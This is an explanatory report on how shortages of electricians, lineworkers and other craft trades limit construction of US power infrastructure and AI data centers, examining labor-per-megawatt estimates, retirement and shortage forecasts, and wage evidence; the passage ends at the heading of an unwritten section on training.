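# Skilled electrical labor as a limit on building power infrastructure

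## What work goes into building power infrastructure, and who does it?

Power infrastructure consists of the plants, lines and substations that produce electricity and deliver it to users. Factories make most of the heavy components, such as turbines, transformers, steel tower members and reels of cable, and crews assemble and connect them on site. Skilled tradespeople such as electricians, pipefitters and welders, known collectively as craft labor, do most of the site work. In the United States, many of them start as apprentices, paid trainees who work under a qualified tradesperson and attend classes for several years. Those who finish become journeymen, who may work without direct supervision, subject to licensing.

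Data centers, which house the servers that run AI systems, have drawn wider attention to this workforce. Construction labor could matter during an AI takeoff, a period in which AI systems improve very fast and demand for computing and electricity rises with them, because a company can copy a new AI model in hours, while crews take months or years to build the power plants, power lines and data centers it needs.

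### From the power plant to the data center

A gas-fired power plant burns gas in a turbine, which turns a generator. Equipment operators grade the site, concrete crews pour the foundations and ironworkers raise the steel frame. Millwrights, the trade that installs and aligns heavy machinery, set the turbine and generator. In the many plants that also make steam from the exhaust heat, boilermakers assemble the boiler, and pipefitters and pipe welders connect it to a steam turbine. Electricians run the heavy cables that carry power and the thinner ones that carry signals to the control room.

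A transformer at the plant then raises the voltage, because a high-voltage line loses less energy as heat for the same power. Lineworkers, who build and repair power lines, put up the towers and string the wires. The line ends at a substation, where transformers change the voltage and operators can switch circuits on and off. Electricians install the substation's switchgear, which consists of the breakers, switches and enclosures that connect, isolate and protect circuits. Relay technicians wire and set the protection relays, which detect faults and trip breakers. Commissioning engineers test the equipment, both individually and as a system, before energization, its first connection to live voltage.

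Inside the data center, electricians connect the server racks to power through more transformers and switchgear, along with backup generators and batteries. Racks for AI draw 40 to 50 kilowatts each, compared with 5 to 10 in a traditional data center, according to *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Air cooling is inadequate at that density, so pipefitters and cooling technicians weld chilled-water pipe and often connect liquid cooling directly to the servers. The electrical tasks are mostly familiar, but the jobs are larger and faster-paced. *A 21st Century Goldrush Inside the Race to Store the World’s Data*, an article from the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), the main American electricians' union, lists pulling wire, bending conduit (the metal pipe that protects cable), and building panels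 and substations.

How much a shortage of one trade delays a project depends partly on whether that trade's tasks are on the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the finish date. A delay to any task on this path delays the whole project, while other tasks can slip for a while without doing so. The effect also depends on whether crews can work on a task in many places at once, because otherwise hiring more crews does not shorten it much.

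### A transmission line

Boardman to Hemingway, a 500-kilovolt line now under construction from Oregon into Idaho, is a useful case because its plan and progress are public. The line is about 300 miles long and has roughly 1,200 tower sites. In *Exhibit U Public Services* (2017), part of the application for an Oregon permit, Idaho Power allowed at least 36 months for construction. It split the route into two stretches of about 150 miles and planned to build both at once, with several crews on each.

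Work begins with surveying, clearing trees, and grading access roads and level pads. Foundation crews then drill holes, place reinforcing steel and pour concrete. Tower crews bolt the steel lattice together in sections on the ground, which the trade calls lacing, and then lift the sections into place with a crane or heavy-lift helicopter.

Crews string the wire last. A helicopter or ground crew threads a light rope through pulleys hung from each tower. A machine called a puller winds the rope in from one end and draws the wire after it, while a tensioner at the other end keeps the wire off the ground. Lineworkers splice the lengths together, adjust the sag so the wire hangs at a safe height, and clamp it to the insulators.

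Idaho Power's traffic plan for the northern stretch of its line appears to allot 9 workers to clearing, 9 to roads and pads, 11 to foundations, 54 to lacing towers, 27 to setting them and 29 to stringing wire. The plan labels these numbers as vehicles carrying two workers each, but they probably count people. The full list, which includes inspectors, mechanics and a substation crew, adds up to 243, the same as the peak workforce the company forecast for that stretch. If so, towers and wire take up well over half of the line's own workforce at the peak.

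Idaho Power's workforce forecast has held up well. The company expected peaks of 243 workers on the northern stretch and 194 on the Oregon part of the southern one. *Boardman to Hemingway Transmission Line Quarterly Construction Update* (Adams and Esterson, 2026) reported more than 400 people at work in June 2026, eleven months after work began. By then crews had finished 52% of the access roads, 56% of the pads and 23% of the towers, so tower crews were already working on some sections while road crews had yet to reach others. Civil and foundation work is scheduled to end in late 2026, and the line is due to be mechanically complete a year later.

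Idaho Power expected to hire about a quarter of the workforce locally, most likely for clearing, road building, hauling, restoration and security. The rest would come from elsewhere and move along the route with the work, many of them for only four to six months. A contractor can go faster by opening more sections, since the plan includes 299 sites for pulling and tensioning wire, but each new section needs its own lineworkers, and they all come from the same traveling pool.

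Replacing an old line takes much the same work. Bonneville Power Administration's *McNary-Roundup No. 1 Transmission Line Rebuild Project Resource Report* (2026) describes the rebuild of a 38.5-mile, 230-kilovolt wood-pole line in the same part of Oregon. It lists 318 new structures, 52 pulling and tensioning sites and about 32 miles of road to build, rebuild or improve. Crews must also replace connections and surge protection inside the existing substations at both ends of the line. Work in an operating substation requires people qualified to be near live equipment.

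Long direct-current lines also need specialists for the converter terminals at each end, where power electronics turn alternating current into direct current and back. TransWest Express, which is developing such a line from Wyoming, has hired Siemens Energy for the terminals and Barnard Construction for the line and ordinary substations. The electrical workers' and operating engineers' unions are also partners in the project.

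### A substation

A substation needs fewer people than a long line. Idaho Power expected the new 20-acre Longhorn Station to peak at 42 workers, while the line crews on the same stretch peaked at 201. Substation work starts with grading, drainage and foundations. Before covering the yard with gravel, the crew buries a grid of bare copper that carries fault current safely into the earth. Ironworkers and electricians then put up steel supports and busbars, the rigid metal conductors that link the circuits.

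Next, riggers move the transformer onto its pad, often from a special heavy trailer. Technicians fit its radiators and bushings (the insulated terminals on top), draw a vacuum to remove moisture, and then fill it with oil. Crews install the breakers and control building around the same time.

Pulling and terminating cables takes longer than the size of the yard would suggest. Each breaker and measuring device needs control cables to the relay panels, and an electrician must connect every conductor to the right terminal. A wiring error can leave a breaker that looks sound but fails to open during a fault. Technicians therefore check the wiring against the drawings, then test the relays and breakers as a system before anyone applies voltage.

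Idaho Power expected the heaviest station traffic during grading and foundation work, long before this stage. San Diego Gas & Electric's crew estimates for an underground line, filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, show a similar decline, from 36 to 62 people for trenches and vaults to 16 to 18 for cabling and 7 to 9 for cable testing and commissioning. An underground line differs from a substation, but the order of work is similar. A project can therefore have plenty of workers at its peak and still have to wait for a few specialists at the end.

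### A gas plant

The most efficient gas plants are combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. Foundations come first and must be exact, because a turbine and generator shaft tolerates very little misalignment. Cranes and jacking systems place the machines, and millwrights then spend weeks leveling and aligning them. Meanwhile, boilermakers stack the factory-made sections of the heat-recovery boiler, and ironworkers build the racks that will carry pipe and cable across the site.

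Pipefitters position each length of the pipe that connects the plant's equipment, and welders qualified for that type of joint weld it. Inspectors examine the welds on high-pressure steam pipes with X-rays or ultrasound. Cable pulling starts once the racks and trays are in place, and the work of connecting the cable ends continues until the last motors and instruments arrive. The startup team then pressure-tests the pipes, blows steam through them to clear out debris, fires the gas turbine for the first time and synchronizes the generator with the grid.

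In *Decarbonizing the US power system presents diverse challenges and opportunities*, Xie, Martin and colleagues assumed that construction takes three years for a gas plant, six for a nuclear plant and one for a solar farm. During the gas plant's three years, much of the work happens at the same time in different parts of the site, but the systems must be started up in order because each depends on the one before it.

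The three kinds of project usually follow the step-by-step pattern below, though a late delivery can change any part of it. When a transformer arrives months behind schedule, its delivery determines when the project can finish, no matter how many workers are waiting.

| Step | Skilled people needed on site | Can it run in parallel? | On the critical path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Line:** clearing, roads, pads | Equipment operators | Yes, at many points | At the start of each section |
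| **Line:** foundations | Drill operators, concrete crews | Yes, by section | Until they run ahead of the tower crews |
| **Line:** tower assembly and erection | Tower crews, crane operators | Yes, once foundations are ready | Often |
| **Line:** stringing | Lineworkers | By section, after the towers stand | Yes |
| **Substation:** civil works | Operators, concrete crews, some electricians | Partly; the yard is small | Yes, early |
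| **Substation:** steel and busbars | Ironworkers, electricians | Yes, alongside the control building | Seldom |
| **Substation:** equipment setting | Riggers, transformer technicians | Partly; large lifts go one at a time | Yes, if the transformer is late |
| **Substation:** cable pulling and termination | Electricians | Pulling yes; few people fit at a relay panel | Often |
| **Substation:** testing | Relay technicians, commissioning engineers | Very little | Yes |
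| **Gas plant:** civil works and steel | Operators, concrete crews, ironworkers | Yes, by area | Early, under the turbines |
| **Gas plant:** turbine and boiler setting | Millwrights, boilermakers, riggers | Partly | Yes |
| **Gas plant:** piping | Pipefitters, qualified welders | Yes, by system | Often |
| **Gas plant:** cable pulling and termination | Electricians, instrument technicians | Yes, by system | Often, near the end |
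| **Gas plant:** testing and startup | Commissioning engineers, operators | Very little | Yes |

### Person-years per megawatt

Planners estimate how many workers a national building program would need by using labor coefficients, which convert megawatts into person-years. A person-year is one person working full time for a year, or about 2,000 hours. In their CSIS study, Navin Girishankar and Karl Smith use 5 person-years per megawatt of data center, 6 per megawatt of generation and 0.05 per megawatt of transmission. They estimate that electricians' work on a data center takes about 1,800 hours per megawatt, or 0.9 person-years, compared with 200 to 400 hours per megawatt of connected load for an ordinary office building.

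For a 1-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) data center with 1 gigawatt of new generation, the sum is:

- data center: 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 person-years
- generation: 1,000 × 6 = 6,000 person-years
- transmission: 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 person-years
- total: 11,050 person-years

Electricians in the data center account for 1.8 million hours, or about 900 person-years, not counting electricians at the power plant. If the whole job took three years, it would employ an average of about 3,700 full-time people. The actual headcount could be lower, because construction crews often work long weeks. IBEW reported members in Columbus, Ohio, working 50 to 60 hours a week on data centers, and someone who works 60 hours a week for 50 weeks supplies one and a half person-years.

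These coefficients are assumptions. CSIS writes that it "set" the three totals and then divided them among ten occupational groups, which include engineers, project managers and office staff as well as the trades. For generation and transmission, it based the division on JEDI, a set of economic models from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (now the National Laboratory of the Rockies). For data centers, it used federal employment data on nonresidential building contractors. Those data probably understate electricians' share of the work, because most electricians who build data centers work for electrical subcontractors, which federal statistics count as a separate industry.

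**Data centers.** A second estimate comes from *The Real Bottleneck for Data Centers Isn’t Power, It’s People* (YazdanPanah, 2026), written for the labor-market firm Chmura. It assumes that a 64-megawatt building takes 1.1 million construction hours over 20 months, with an average of 317 workers and a peak of 750. That is about 17,200 hours, or 8.6 person-years, per megawatt, some 70% more than CSIS's figure of 5. YazdanPanah also cites a workforce study with a far lower figure, a peak of 0.7 to 2.0 workers per megawatt on jobs of 18 to 36 months. Even if the peak lasted throughout, that would be only 1 to 6 person-years per megawatt. CSIS's figure falls within this wide range.

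The estimate of 5 person-years per megawatt is also compatible with a very fast project. An executive at the contractor Rosendin Electric told IBEW that the company had taken 32 megawatts from bare ground to commissioning in six months, with three shifts at the peak. By that estimate, the project needed 160 person-years of work, or an average of 320 full-time workers for half a year.

CSIS's figure for electricians, 0.9 person-years per megawatt, looks weaker. IBEW's *The DATA CENTER Surge* describes Meta's site at Holly Ridge, Louisiana, where the company expects 5,000 construction jobs. According to the article, the local union may need to find 1,000 or 2,000 electricians for five or perhaps ten years. *Data Center Surge Beckons Electrical Workers* (O'Mara, 2026) reports that the site will have more than 2 gigawatts of computing capacity. Even the lowest labor estimate, 1,000 electricians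 for five years, gives about 2.5 person-years per megawatt, almost three times CSIS's figure. This is a rough guess about future demand, because the local's business manager said that no one knows the number, and two gas plants on the site may account for some of the work.

The CSIS figure is better supported for generation. JEDI defines a job as 2,080 hours of work and separates on-site labor from equipment manufacturing. NLR's *Interpreting JEDI Results* gives an example in which a 100-megawatt solar-thermal plant supports just over 2,000 local jobs during construction, almost 600 of them in the construction sector. Those construction-sector jobs amount to close to 6 person-years per megawatt.

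For gas, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2023) estimated lower numbers, 4.7 full-time workers for a year per megawatt of new combined-cycle capacity and 3.8 for simple combustion turbines. EPA started from national employment in gas-fired power in 2019, assigned part of it to new construction according to construction's share of spending, and divided by the capacity that came online that year. These industry averages are below 6 even though they include people who work off site, so 6 is probably too high for gas. Plant size should not change the estimates much, because Xie and colleagues found that JEDI's jobs per megawatt for combined-cycle plants barely vary with capacity.

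EPA's figure for solar is 10.6 per megawatt, but that includes manufacturing and wholesale trade. Its data show 31,452 people working in installation and project development for large solar farms in 2019, when 5,406 megawatts came online. That is 5.8 people per megawatt, again close to CSIS's figure.

But a megawatt of solar capacity produces much less energy over a year than a megawatt of gas running steadily, so NLR advises comparing plants by energy. Based on EPA's output and capacity figures, American solar farms ran at about 22% of their maximum output in 2019. Generating as much energy in a year as a constant 1-gigawatt load uses would therefore take about 4.5 gigawatts of panels and some 26,000 person-years of work, not counting batteries. The 6,000 person-years in the worked example apply to gas or another plant that can run around the clock.

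CSIS's coefficient of 0.05 person-years per megawatt is too low for any long transmission line. TransWest Express will carry 3,000 megawatts over 730 miles, so the coefficient gives 150 person-years for the whole project. The Electricity Forum's *Interior Department Approves The Record Of Decision For The TransWest Express* gives up to 1,500 direct construction jobs a year for three years. If those jobs were full time and stayed at the maximum throughout, the line would take 4,500 person-years, or 1.5 per megawatt. On Boardman to Hemingway, 400 workers would work 150 person-years in four and a half months, and the schedule runs for about 30 months. That line is not unusually labor-intensive, since developers' estimates in *Electric Transmission Facilities and Energy Corridors* put its peak at about 500 jobs, compared with 1,100 to 1,200 for Gateway West, a 1,150-mile project in Wyoming and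 Idaho.

JEDI also gives a higher estimate. *Jobs and Economic Development Impact (JEDI) Models* (Avelino, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a $29.8 million line that needs 58 person-years of construction labor, or roughly two per million dollars, plus 11 person-years of related services. *Transmission and Jobs* (Goggin, 2020) estimated that 100 gigawatts of new transmission would cost about $75 billion. Together, these figures imply about 1.5 person-years of construction labor per megawatt, though the dollar values come from different years and JEDI counts only local labor.

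Goggin's own estimate is four times higher, at 600,000 direct jobs, or 6 per megawatt. It comes from conventional economic models, which normally count jobs tied to the equipment and materials installed on site as direct jobs, so it overstates site labor.

CSIS's coefficient doesn't account for the length of the line. TransWest Express needs up to 6 person-years per mile based on the figures above, and Boardman to Hemingway needs about 3 if its June 2026 workforce stays for the full schedule. At those rates, the 50 person-years in the 1-gigawatt example would build 8 to 15 miles of line. That may be enough for a data center next to its power plant, but not for one that draws on distant wind or solar farms.

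| For 1 GW | CSIS, person-years | Alternative, person-years | Basis of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | 5,000 | 8,600 | YazdanPanah, 64 MW building |
| Generation (gas) | 6,000 | 4,700 | EPA, industry average |
| Transmission | 50 | 1,500 | TransWest Express, maximum jobs |
| Total | 11,050 | 14,800 | |

The alternative total is about a third higher than CSIS's, a modest difference given how rough the inputs are. The correction for lineworkers is far larger. Anyone who uses the CSIS coefficient to plan lineworker training could underestimate the number needed by a factor of thirty.

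### The electrical share of data center cost

By CSIS's figures, electricians supply 0.9 of the 5 person-years per megawatt, or 18% of the labor in a data center. IBEW's figure of 45% to 70% is a share of cost rather than labor, so it doesn't contradict CSIS's. Two executives, Paul Mella of the electrical contractor Dynalectric and Ron Rockwood of Sabey Data Centers, originally gave it as their estimate of the electrical subcontractor's share of construction cost. The union's later article applied it to the "entire budget" for construction. *A dire electrician shortage is a 'life or death' threat* (Fore, 2026) then gave it as the share of "electrical work", which a reader could easily take to mean labor.

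Neither IBEW article specifies whether the subcontractor's share includes equipment, but it probably does. IBEW describes 100-megawatt buildings that cost a billion dollars, or $10 million per megawatt. A 45% share would give the electrical subcontractor $4.5 million per megawatt. Journeymen in the Washington area earn about $59.50 an hour, according to Fore, so $100 is a reasonable allowance for an hour of labor with benefits and overhead. At that rate, the whole subcontract would buy 45,000 hours of labor per megawatt, more than twice YazdanPanah's estimate of 17,200 for all trades combined.

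Most of the money must therefore go to other things. Electrical subcontractors commonly supply cable and conduit, and on many projects they also buy the switchgear, generators and battery systems, which are expensive. CSIS's 1,800 electrician-hours would cost about $180,000 per megawatt, under 2% of the price of such a building. Even the 2.5 person-years per megawatt from the Louisiana example would be only about 5%.

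Headcounts are a better guide to how many electricians a data center needs. If electricians fill 1,000 to 2,000 of the 5,000 construction jobs at Holly Ridge, they would make up 20% to 40% of the construction workforce.

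## How short of electrical workers is the United States?

Electricians held about 821,000 jobs in the United States in 2025, according to *Electricians*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) profile updated in November 2026. BLS expects that number to rise by 75,900, or 9%, to 896,900 by 2035, compared with 3% growth for all occupations. About two-thirds of electricians work for electrical contractors. The rest include self-employed electricians, who often wire houses, and maintenance staff in factories.

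Lineworkers are a much smaller group. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers* reports 127,400 jobs in 2024 and projects 135,800 by 2034, an increase of 7%. Nearly half of lineworkers work for utilities, and 30% work for companies that build utility systems. Federal household survey data in FRED's *Employed full time* (2026) show 145,000 full-time employees in 2025, up from 127,000 in 2024 and 111,000 in 2022. Such surveys reach few lineworkers, so the yearly changes are unreliable, but the figures show no sign that the trade is shrinking.

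### Age and retirement

Electricians are slightly younger than the American workforce as a whole, although warnings of a shortage often start with their age. Nearly one in five electricians is 55 or older, according to Anirban Basu, chief economist of the trade association Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), quoted in *Data Center Rush Worsens Shortages of Power, Grid Workers* (Rochas, 2026). For all American workers in 2024, the share was about 23%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age*. About 39% of electricians were 45 or older in May 2023 (Fortune, 2026), compared with 43% of all workers in 2024.

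Fore reported that nearly 30% of union electricians are between 50 and 70, which is about the share expected in a stable trade. If equal numbers of people joined at 20 every year and all of them left at 62, 29% would be over 50 at any time.

Some of the retirement wave has also already passed. The National Association of Home Builders (2025) found that baby boomers' share of the construction labor force had fallen from 20.6% to 14.2% by 2023. In a 2023 survey cited by Goldman Sachs, more than half of utility workers had less than ten years of experience.

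The press cites three retirement figures, which cover different groups and periods. The first is that 20,000 electricians retire each year. Neither Fore nor The Texas Tribune, which reported it as the number leaving the workforce, gave a source, but the figure is plausible. In the mid-2000s, the trade magazine Electrical Contractor cited labor researcher Robert Gasperow's finding that most electricians retire at 62. If all electricians retired at that age, those now 52 or older would leave within ten years. The age shares above suggest that this is about a quarter of electricians, or roughly 20,000 a year.

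The second figure, 10,000 retirements a year, goes back at least to *Battle of the Ages*, a late-2010s article in Electrical Wholesaling. It cited a National Electrical Contractors Association (NECA) estimate that 7,000 electricians joined the industry each year while 10,000 retired. These numbers probably describe NECA's own members, who employ only part of the workforce. *Help Wanted* (Swedberg, 2017) reported a similar NECA estimate explicitly for its members, who needed 15,000 additional workers a year, half of them to replace retirees. IBEW Local 3, a branch of the electricians' union, later applied the 10,000 to the whole country and changed "retire" to "retire or change careers". That version can't be right, because the trade would be shrinking by 3,000 people a year.

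The third figure is that 41% of construction workers will retire by 2031. It comes from NCCER's *Restoring the Dignity of Work* (2018), a policy paper from a construction training foundation. In a footnote, the paper attributes the figure to January 2017 estimates by a consulting firm, Construction Industry Resources, but it does not explain the method. The 41% therefore refers to people who were working in about 2017 and covers some 14 years. Pearson, an education company, later described it as 41% of "today's workforce", and Rochas applied it in May 2026 to the current workforce, which treats 14 years of retirements as if they would happen in five. The same consultants expected 29% to retire by 2026, which leaves 12% of the 2017 workforce to retire between 2026 and 2031.

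### What "openings" means

BLS expects about 72,700 openings for electricians each year. An opening is either a new job or an existing one whose holder has retired, left the labor force or moved to another occupation. Growth of 75,900 jobs over ten years accounts for about 7,600 openings a year. The other 65,000 or so, about 90%, come from turnover. The proportions are similar for lineworkers, where growth accounts for 840 of the 10,700 openings a year.

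Many writers treat openings as new demand or as a shortfall. CSIS, for example, used the previous edition of the projections and wrote that 9% growth would create 81,000 openings for electricians a year. IBEW Local 3 made a larger error by reporting that BLS expected employment to grow 6% "annually", when the 6% was for a whole decade. At 6% a year, the number of electricians would grow by almost 80% in ten years.

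Between those two editions, the number of openings fell from 81,000 to 72,700 a year, while projected growth stayed at 9%. It is more likely that BLS lowered its estimate of turnover than that the shortage eased by a tenth in one year, so the number of openings is not a good measure of the shortfall.

BLS projections are also a poor test of whether a shortage exists, because they estimate how many people will hold jobs and leave out jobs that go unfilled. Basu expects demand for electricians to exceed the projections.

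### Forecasts of extra workers

Forecasts of how many workers the country needs range from 63,000 to more than half a million, mostly because they count different things.

| Forecast | Extra workers | Who is included | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | 75,900 | Electricians, all uses | 2025–2035 |
| CSIS | 63,000, over 100,000 or over 140,000 | Ten occupational groups building AI data centers and their power supply | By 2030 |
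| Goldman Sachs, grid | 207,000 | Transmission and interconnection workers | By 2030 |
| Goldman Sachs, other power | 300,000 | Manufacturing, construction and operation of power technologies | By 2030 |
| ABC | 349,000 | All construction workers | 2026 alone |

CSIS based its three numbers on three possible courses for AI investment. In the low case, investment peaks in 2025 and then falls, as it did after the dot-com boom. In the middle case, the surge lasts until 2028, following the pattern of the spread of personal computers. In the high case, investment continues beyond 2030 on the scale of electrification before the First World War. CSIS presents all three as sensitivity tests rather than predictions, and it counts workers needed on top of ordinary growth.

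The high case includes 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2030. If companies built 50 gigawatts of data centers to use that power, CSIS's own labor estimate implies that the electrical work inside them would occupy an average of 9,000 electricians for five years, or 1% of the country's electricians. The higher estimate from Meta's site in Louisiana implies 25,000, or 3%. Neither figure includes the electricians who would build the power plants.

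Goldman Sachs bases its estimate on total electricity demand, which it expects to grow by 2.5% a year from 2023 to 2030, with data centers contributing one percentage point. It estimates that 207,000 additional grid workers will be needed, or 386,000 including replacements for retirees. The lower number is about 25 times the growth in lineworker jobs that BLS projects over a decade. Goldman Sachs includes other grid occupations, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

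ABC's forecast is a poor measure of the need for electricians because it covers construction workers of all kinds, from roofers to road crews, and depends heavily on construction spending. According to Construction Owners, a trade publication, ABC estimated a need for 439,000 workers in 2025, 349,000 in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027. The 2026 figure was lower because ABC expected spending to grow more slowly, even though data center construction was booming.

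The forecasts overlap, so adding them together would count many of the same people twice. Fore also cites projections that AI will require more than 300,000 new electricians over the next decade, four times the growth that BLS expects from all causes. In the mid-2000s, Electrical Contractor warned of a shortage of 300,000 electricians within five years, mostly because of retirements. Instead, according to Fore, the 2008 recession put nearly a quarter of the IBEW's construction members out of work.

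### OpenAI's 20%

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that the company's plans for the next five years would require about 20% of the existing workforce in certain skilled trades, such as "specialized electricians and mechanics" (Lehane, 2025). The estimate comes from an analysis that OpenAI commissioned.

In its announcement the same day, *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), OpenAI worded this differently, saying that "the country" would need 20% of its current skilled trades workforce to support new data centers and energy infrastructure. A reader could take this to mean the needs of every AI company and every trade, although the underlying analysis covered only OpenAI's plans.

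Neither document lists the trades or explains the method. Twenty percent of all electricians would be about 164,000 people. At the time, OpenAI had committed to 10 gigawatts of data centers. Building them would take about 5,000 electricians five years, even at the higher labor estimate. The analysis must therefore have assumed much larger plans, used a narrow definition of "specialized electricians", or counted workers in some other way. The letter asked for federal help with training, so OpenAI had a reason to emphasize the need for workers.

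### Pay

In the latest BLS figures, electricians' pay is not rising faster than other people's. This suggests that there is no nationwide shortage, because employers competing for too few electricians should be driving their pay up faster.

| Median annual pay | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | $62,350 | $63,190 | 1.3% |
| Lineworkers | $92,560 | $95,320 | 3.0% |
| All occupations | $49,500 | $50,980 | 3.0% |

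Consumer prices rose about 2.4% over those twelve months. After inflation, median pay fell by about 1% for electricians and rose by a little over 0.5% for lineworkers.

Median pay can fall behind even when every worker gets a good raise, if many new people join at low pay. Suppose five electricians earn $45,000, $55,000, $63,000, $70,000 and $80,000, for a median of $63,000. Their employer raises everyone's pay by 5% and hires two apprentices at $40,000. The median of the seven is now $57,750.

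More apprentices are joining the trade, but probably not enough to explain why electricians' median pay lagged the 3% rise for all occupations. The Electrical Worker (2025), the IBEW's newspaper, reported that the union's main apprenticeship program for electricians had grown from about 36,000 people to more than 52,000 in four years. That is about 4,000 more a year, or half a percent of all electricians. Given how widely electricians' pay is spread, this would lower the median by perhaps $100 to $150 a year, but the median was about $1,000 short of matching the 3% rise. New entrants could account for the whole shortfall only if there had been some 33,000 more low-paid workers in a single year. Nonunion apprentices add to the effect, but they are unlikely to account for the rest.

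The BLS medians are also slow to reflect a sudden rise in pay, because each estimate pools three years of employer surveys. They exclude overtime, which can be a large part of what data center electricians earn. More recent figures for construction as a whole are stronger. According to Rochas, average hourly earnings for production and nonsupervisory workers rose 4.8% in the year to April 2026, to $38.73.

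Those averages cover all trades, and electricians' pay may not be rising the fastest. Payscale's *Are AI data centers fueling wage growth in construction jobs?* ranks construction jobs by growth in base pay over twelve months. Its top ten includes a welding job at 8.3% and a plumbing job at 5.6%, but no electrician job. The tenth job gained 3.6%, so no electrician job in the ranking gained more than that.

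### Pay near data centers

Large raises in the places where companies are building might not show up in national figures. Gusto, a payroll company that serves more than 400,000 small and medium-sized businesses, looked for such raises in its own records for *Skilled Trade Workers Are Earning More in America’s AI Data Center Hotspots*. The study covered seven occupations between December 2023 and December 2025, and compared workers in the top 10% of counties by data center power capacity with workers everywhere else.

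Median pay was $5,634 a month in the data center counties and $5,262 elsewhere, a difference of 7.1%. After Gusto adjusted for living costs, company size and the mix of occupations, the difference was 5.8%. Plumbers and pipefitters earned 20% more in the data center counties and cooling mechanics earned 4.3% more, but electricians earned 2.5% less.

Gusto attributes its result for electricians to the absence from its data of the large union contractors that do much of the electrical work on data centers. That is reasonable, but if those contractors were causing a local shortage, small firms nearby should have had to raise pay too. The study also can't establish that data centers caused any of the differences, because it compares places rather than tracking pay in the same places before and after construction began.

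Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found a much larger premium in job advertisements. For installation and maintenance jobs on Indeed that mentioned data centers, the median advertised hourly wage was 42%, or about $10, higher than for other jobs in the same field. Where employers advertised annual pay, the premium was only 12%. Postings in all fields that contained the term "data center" more than doubled in two years, while total US postings fell by about 12%.

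These numbers are weaker evidence about construction electricians than they seem. The ten largest technology companies placed 71% of the data center postings in 2026, so most postings come from owners and operators rather than the electrical contractors who build for them. The installation and maintenance category includes people who install servers and network cables. The search also picks up jobs that only mention a data center, and the 42% figure is not adjusted for location or experience.

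Indeed Hiring Lab's follow-up study compared advertisements with the same job title and found that the median salary for construction managers and superintendents was $30,000 higher in data center postings. Employers also advertised relocation help 2.7 times as often for data center installation and maintenance jobs as for others in the field. However, they rarely offered signing bonuses, an obvious tool for a company desperate to hire.

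Pay records from large electrical contractors would best show how much the data center boom has raised wages, but neither Gusto nor Indeed has them. Union journeymen around Washington, the largest data center market, earn $59.50 an hour, nearly twice the national median of $30.38. Union pay in an expensive city would be well above the median even without the boom, so this gap doesn't measure the boom's effect.

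### What employers report

Technology companies describe a more severe shortage than the pay data suggest. Fore reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called the shortage of electrical talent the main problem slowing the company's data center expansion in the United States. Smith said that some electricians were commuting as far as 75 miles and others were relocating temporarily.

It is harder to find evidence that a shortage of workers has delayed a particular project. Bloomberg reported that Oracle had moved the completion of some data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, partly because of labor shortages. Oracle disputed the report and told Fore that its projects were "on schedule and on plan".

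Deloitte examined job postings from 2023 to 2025 in 39 occupations and found that power companies and data center developers were seeking the same workers in more than a third of new postings. In a federal survey for 2024 that Rochas cites, 59% of utility employers reported difficulty hiring lineworkers. Zach Wald, who oversees construction at the solar developer Vesper Energy, told Rochas that projects could take longer over the next three to five years in areas with few workers. Vesper had less trouble in West Texas, where local workers had trained on years of renewable energy projects. More than 300 local people worked on its Hornet solar plant.

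Contractors as a group were less worried. In a survey that the Associated General Contractors of America (AGC) published in January 2026, 28% of construction firms expected hiring craft workers to become harder during the year, 26% expected it to remain difficult, about 35% expected no change, and 12% expected it to get easier. HBI (2025), a training organization for the homebuilding industry, expected demand for construction labor to stay soft in the short term. In September 2026, a survey by AGC and NCCER (2026) found that worker shortages were still affecting projects despite a softer market, but that demand differed greatly between parts of the industry.

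### Local and specialist shortages

National evidence doesn't show a general shortage of electricians, but some places clearly have one. Data centers accounted for about 0.6% of US job postings in 2026, compared with 8% in the Washington area, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. In Columbus, Ohio; Jackson, Mississippi; and Reno, Nevada, the ten largest technology companies' share of local postings rose from under 2% in mid-2025 to more than 10% a year later.

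Large cities can often meet such a surge with workers who live nearby. In the first half of 2026, 68% of applications for data center jobs in the Washington, D.C., area came from people already living there, compared with 7% in Washington Court House, a small town in Ohio. The union local that covers the D.C. area has doubled its membership since 2018, to more than 14,700.

In Abilene, Texas, a very large construction project has drawn electrical workers away from local firms in a small labor market. OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Crusoe are building a 4-million-square-foot data center on the edge of the city. Gene Lantrip, a homebuilder, told The Texas Tribune that the electrical subcontractor on Lantrip's houses had lost two lead workers and several helpers to the project. Houses now take two months longer to build. Scotty Wristen, who owns an electrical firm in the city, lost five workers.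 Wristen pays $20 an hour, while the data center pays $35, plus overtime and a daily allowance.

The data center got its electricians, but homebuyers had to wait. A local shortage can therefore hurt others without delaying the project that caused it, as long as the developer can outbid other employers. A full-time worker at $20 an hour earns about $41,600 a year, less than roughly 90% of American electricians, although Wristen's figure may include helpers and apprentices. The $35 an hour that drew workers away from Abilene's builders is only 15% above the national median for electricians, so their departure is weak evidence of a national shortage.

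Shortages of specialists are harder to detect because BLS puts electricians who wire houses in the same category as those who connect high-capacity switchgear. Goldman Sachs considers transmission jobs harder to fill than jobs building solar and wind farms because they require more training. Gusto's data also suggest that experienced workers are harder to find than workers in general. Baby boomers in the seven trades earned about 19% more in data center counties than elsewhere, while workers aged 18 to 28 earned 5.4% more.

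A contractor who loses experienced workers can still hire beginners. Wristen has hired apprentices straight out of high school, and expects each of them to make small, costly mistakes for four or five months, even on houses.

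## How long does it take to train an electrician or lineworker, and can it be shortened?

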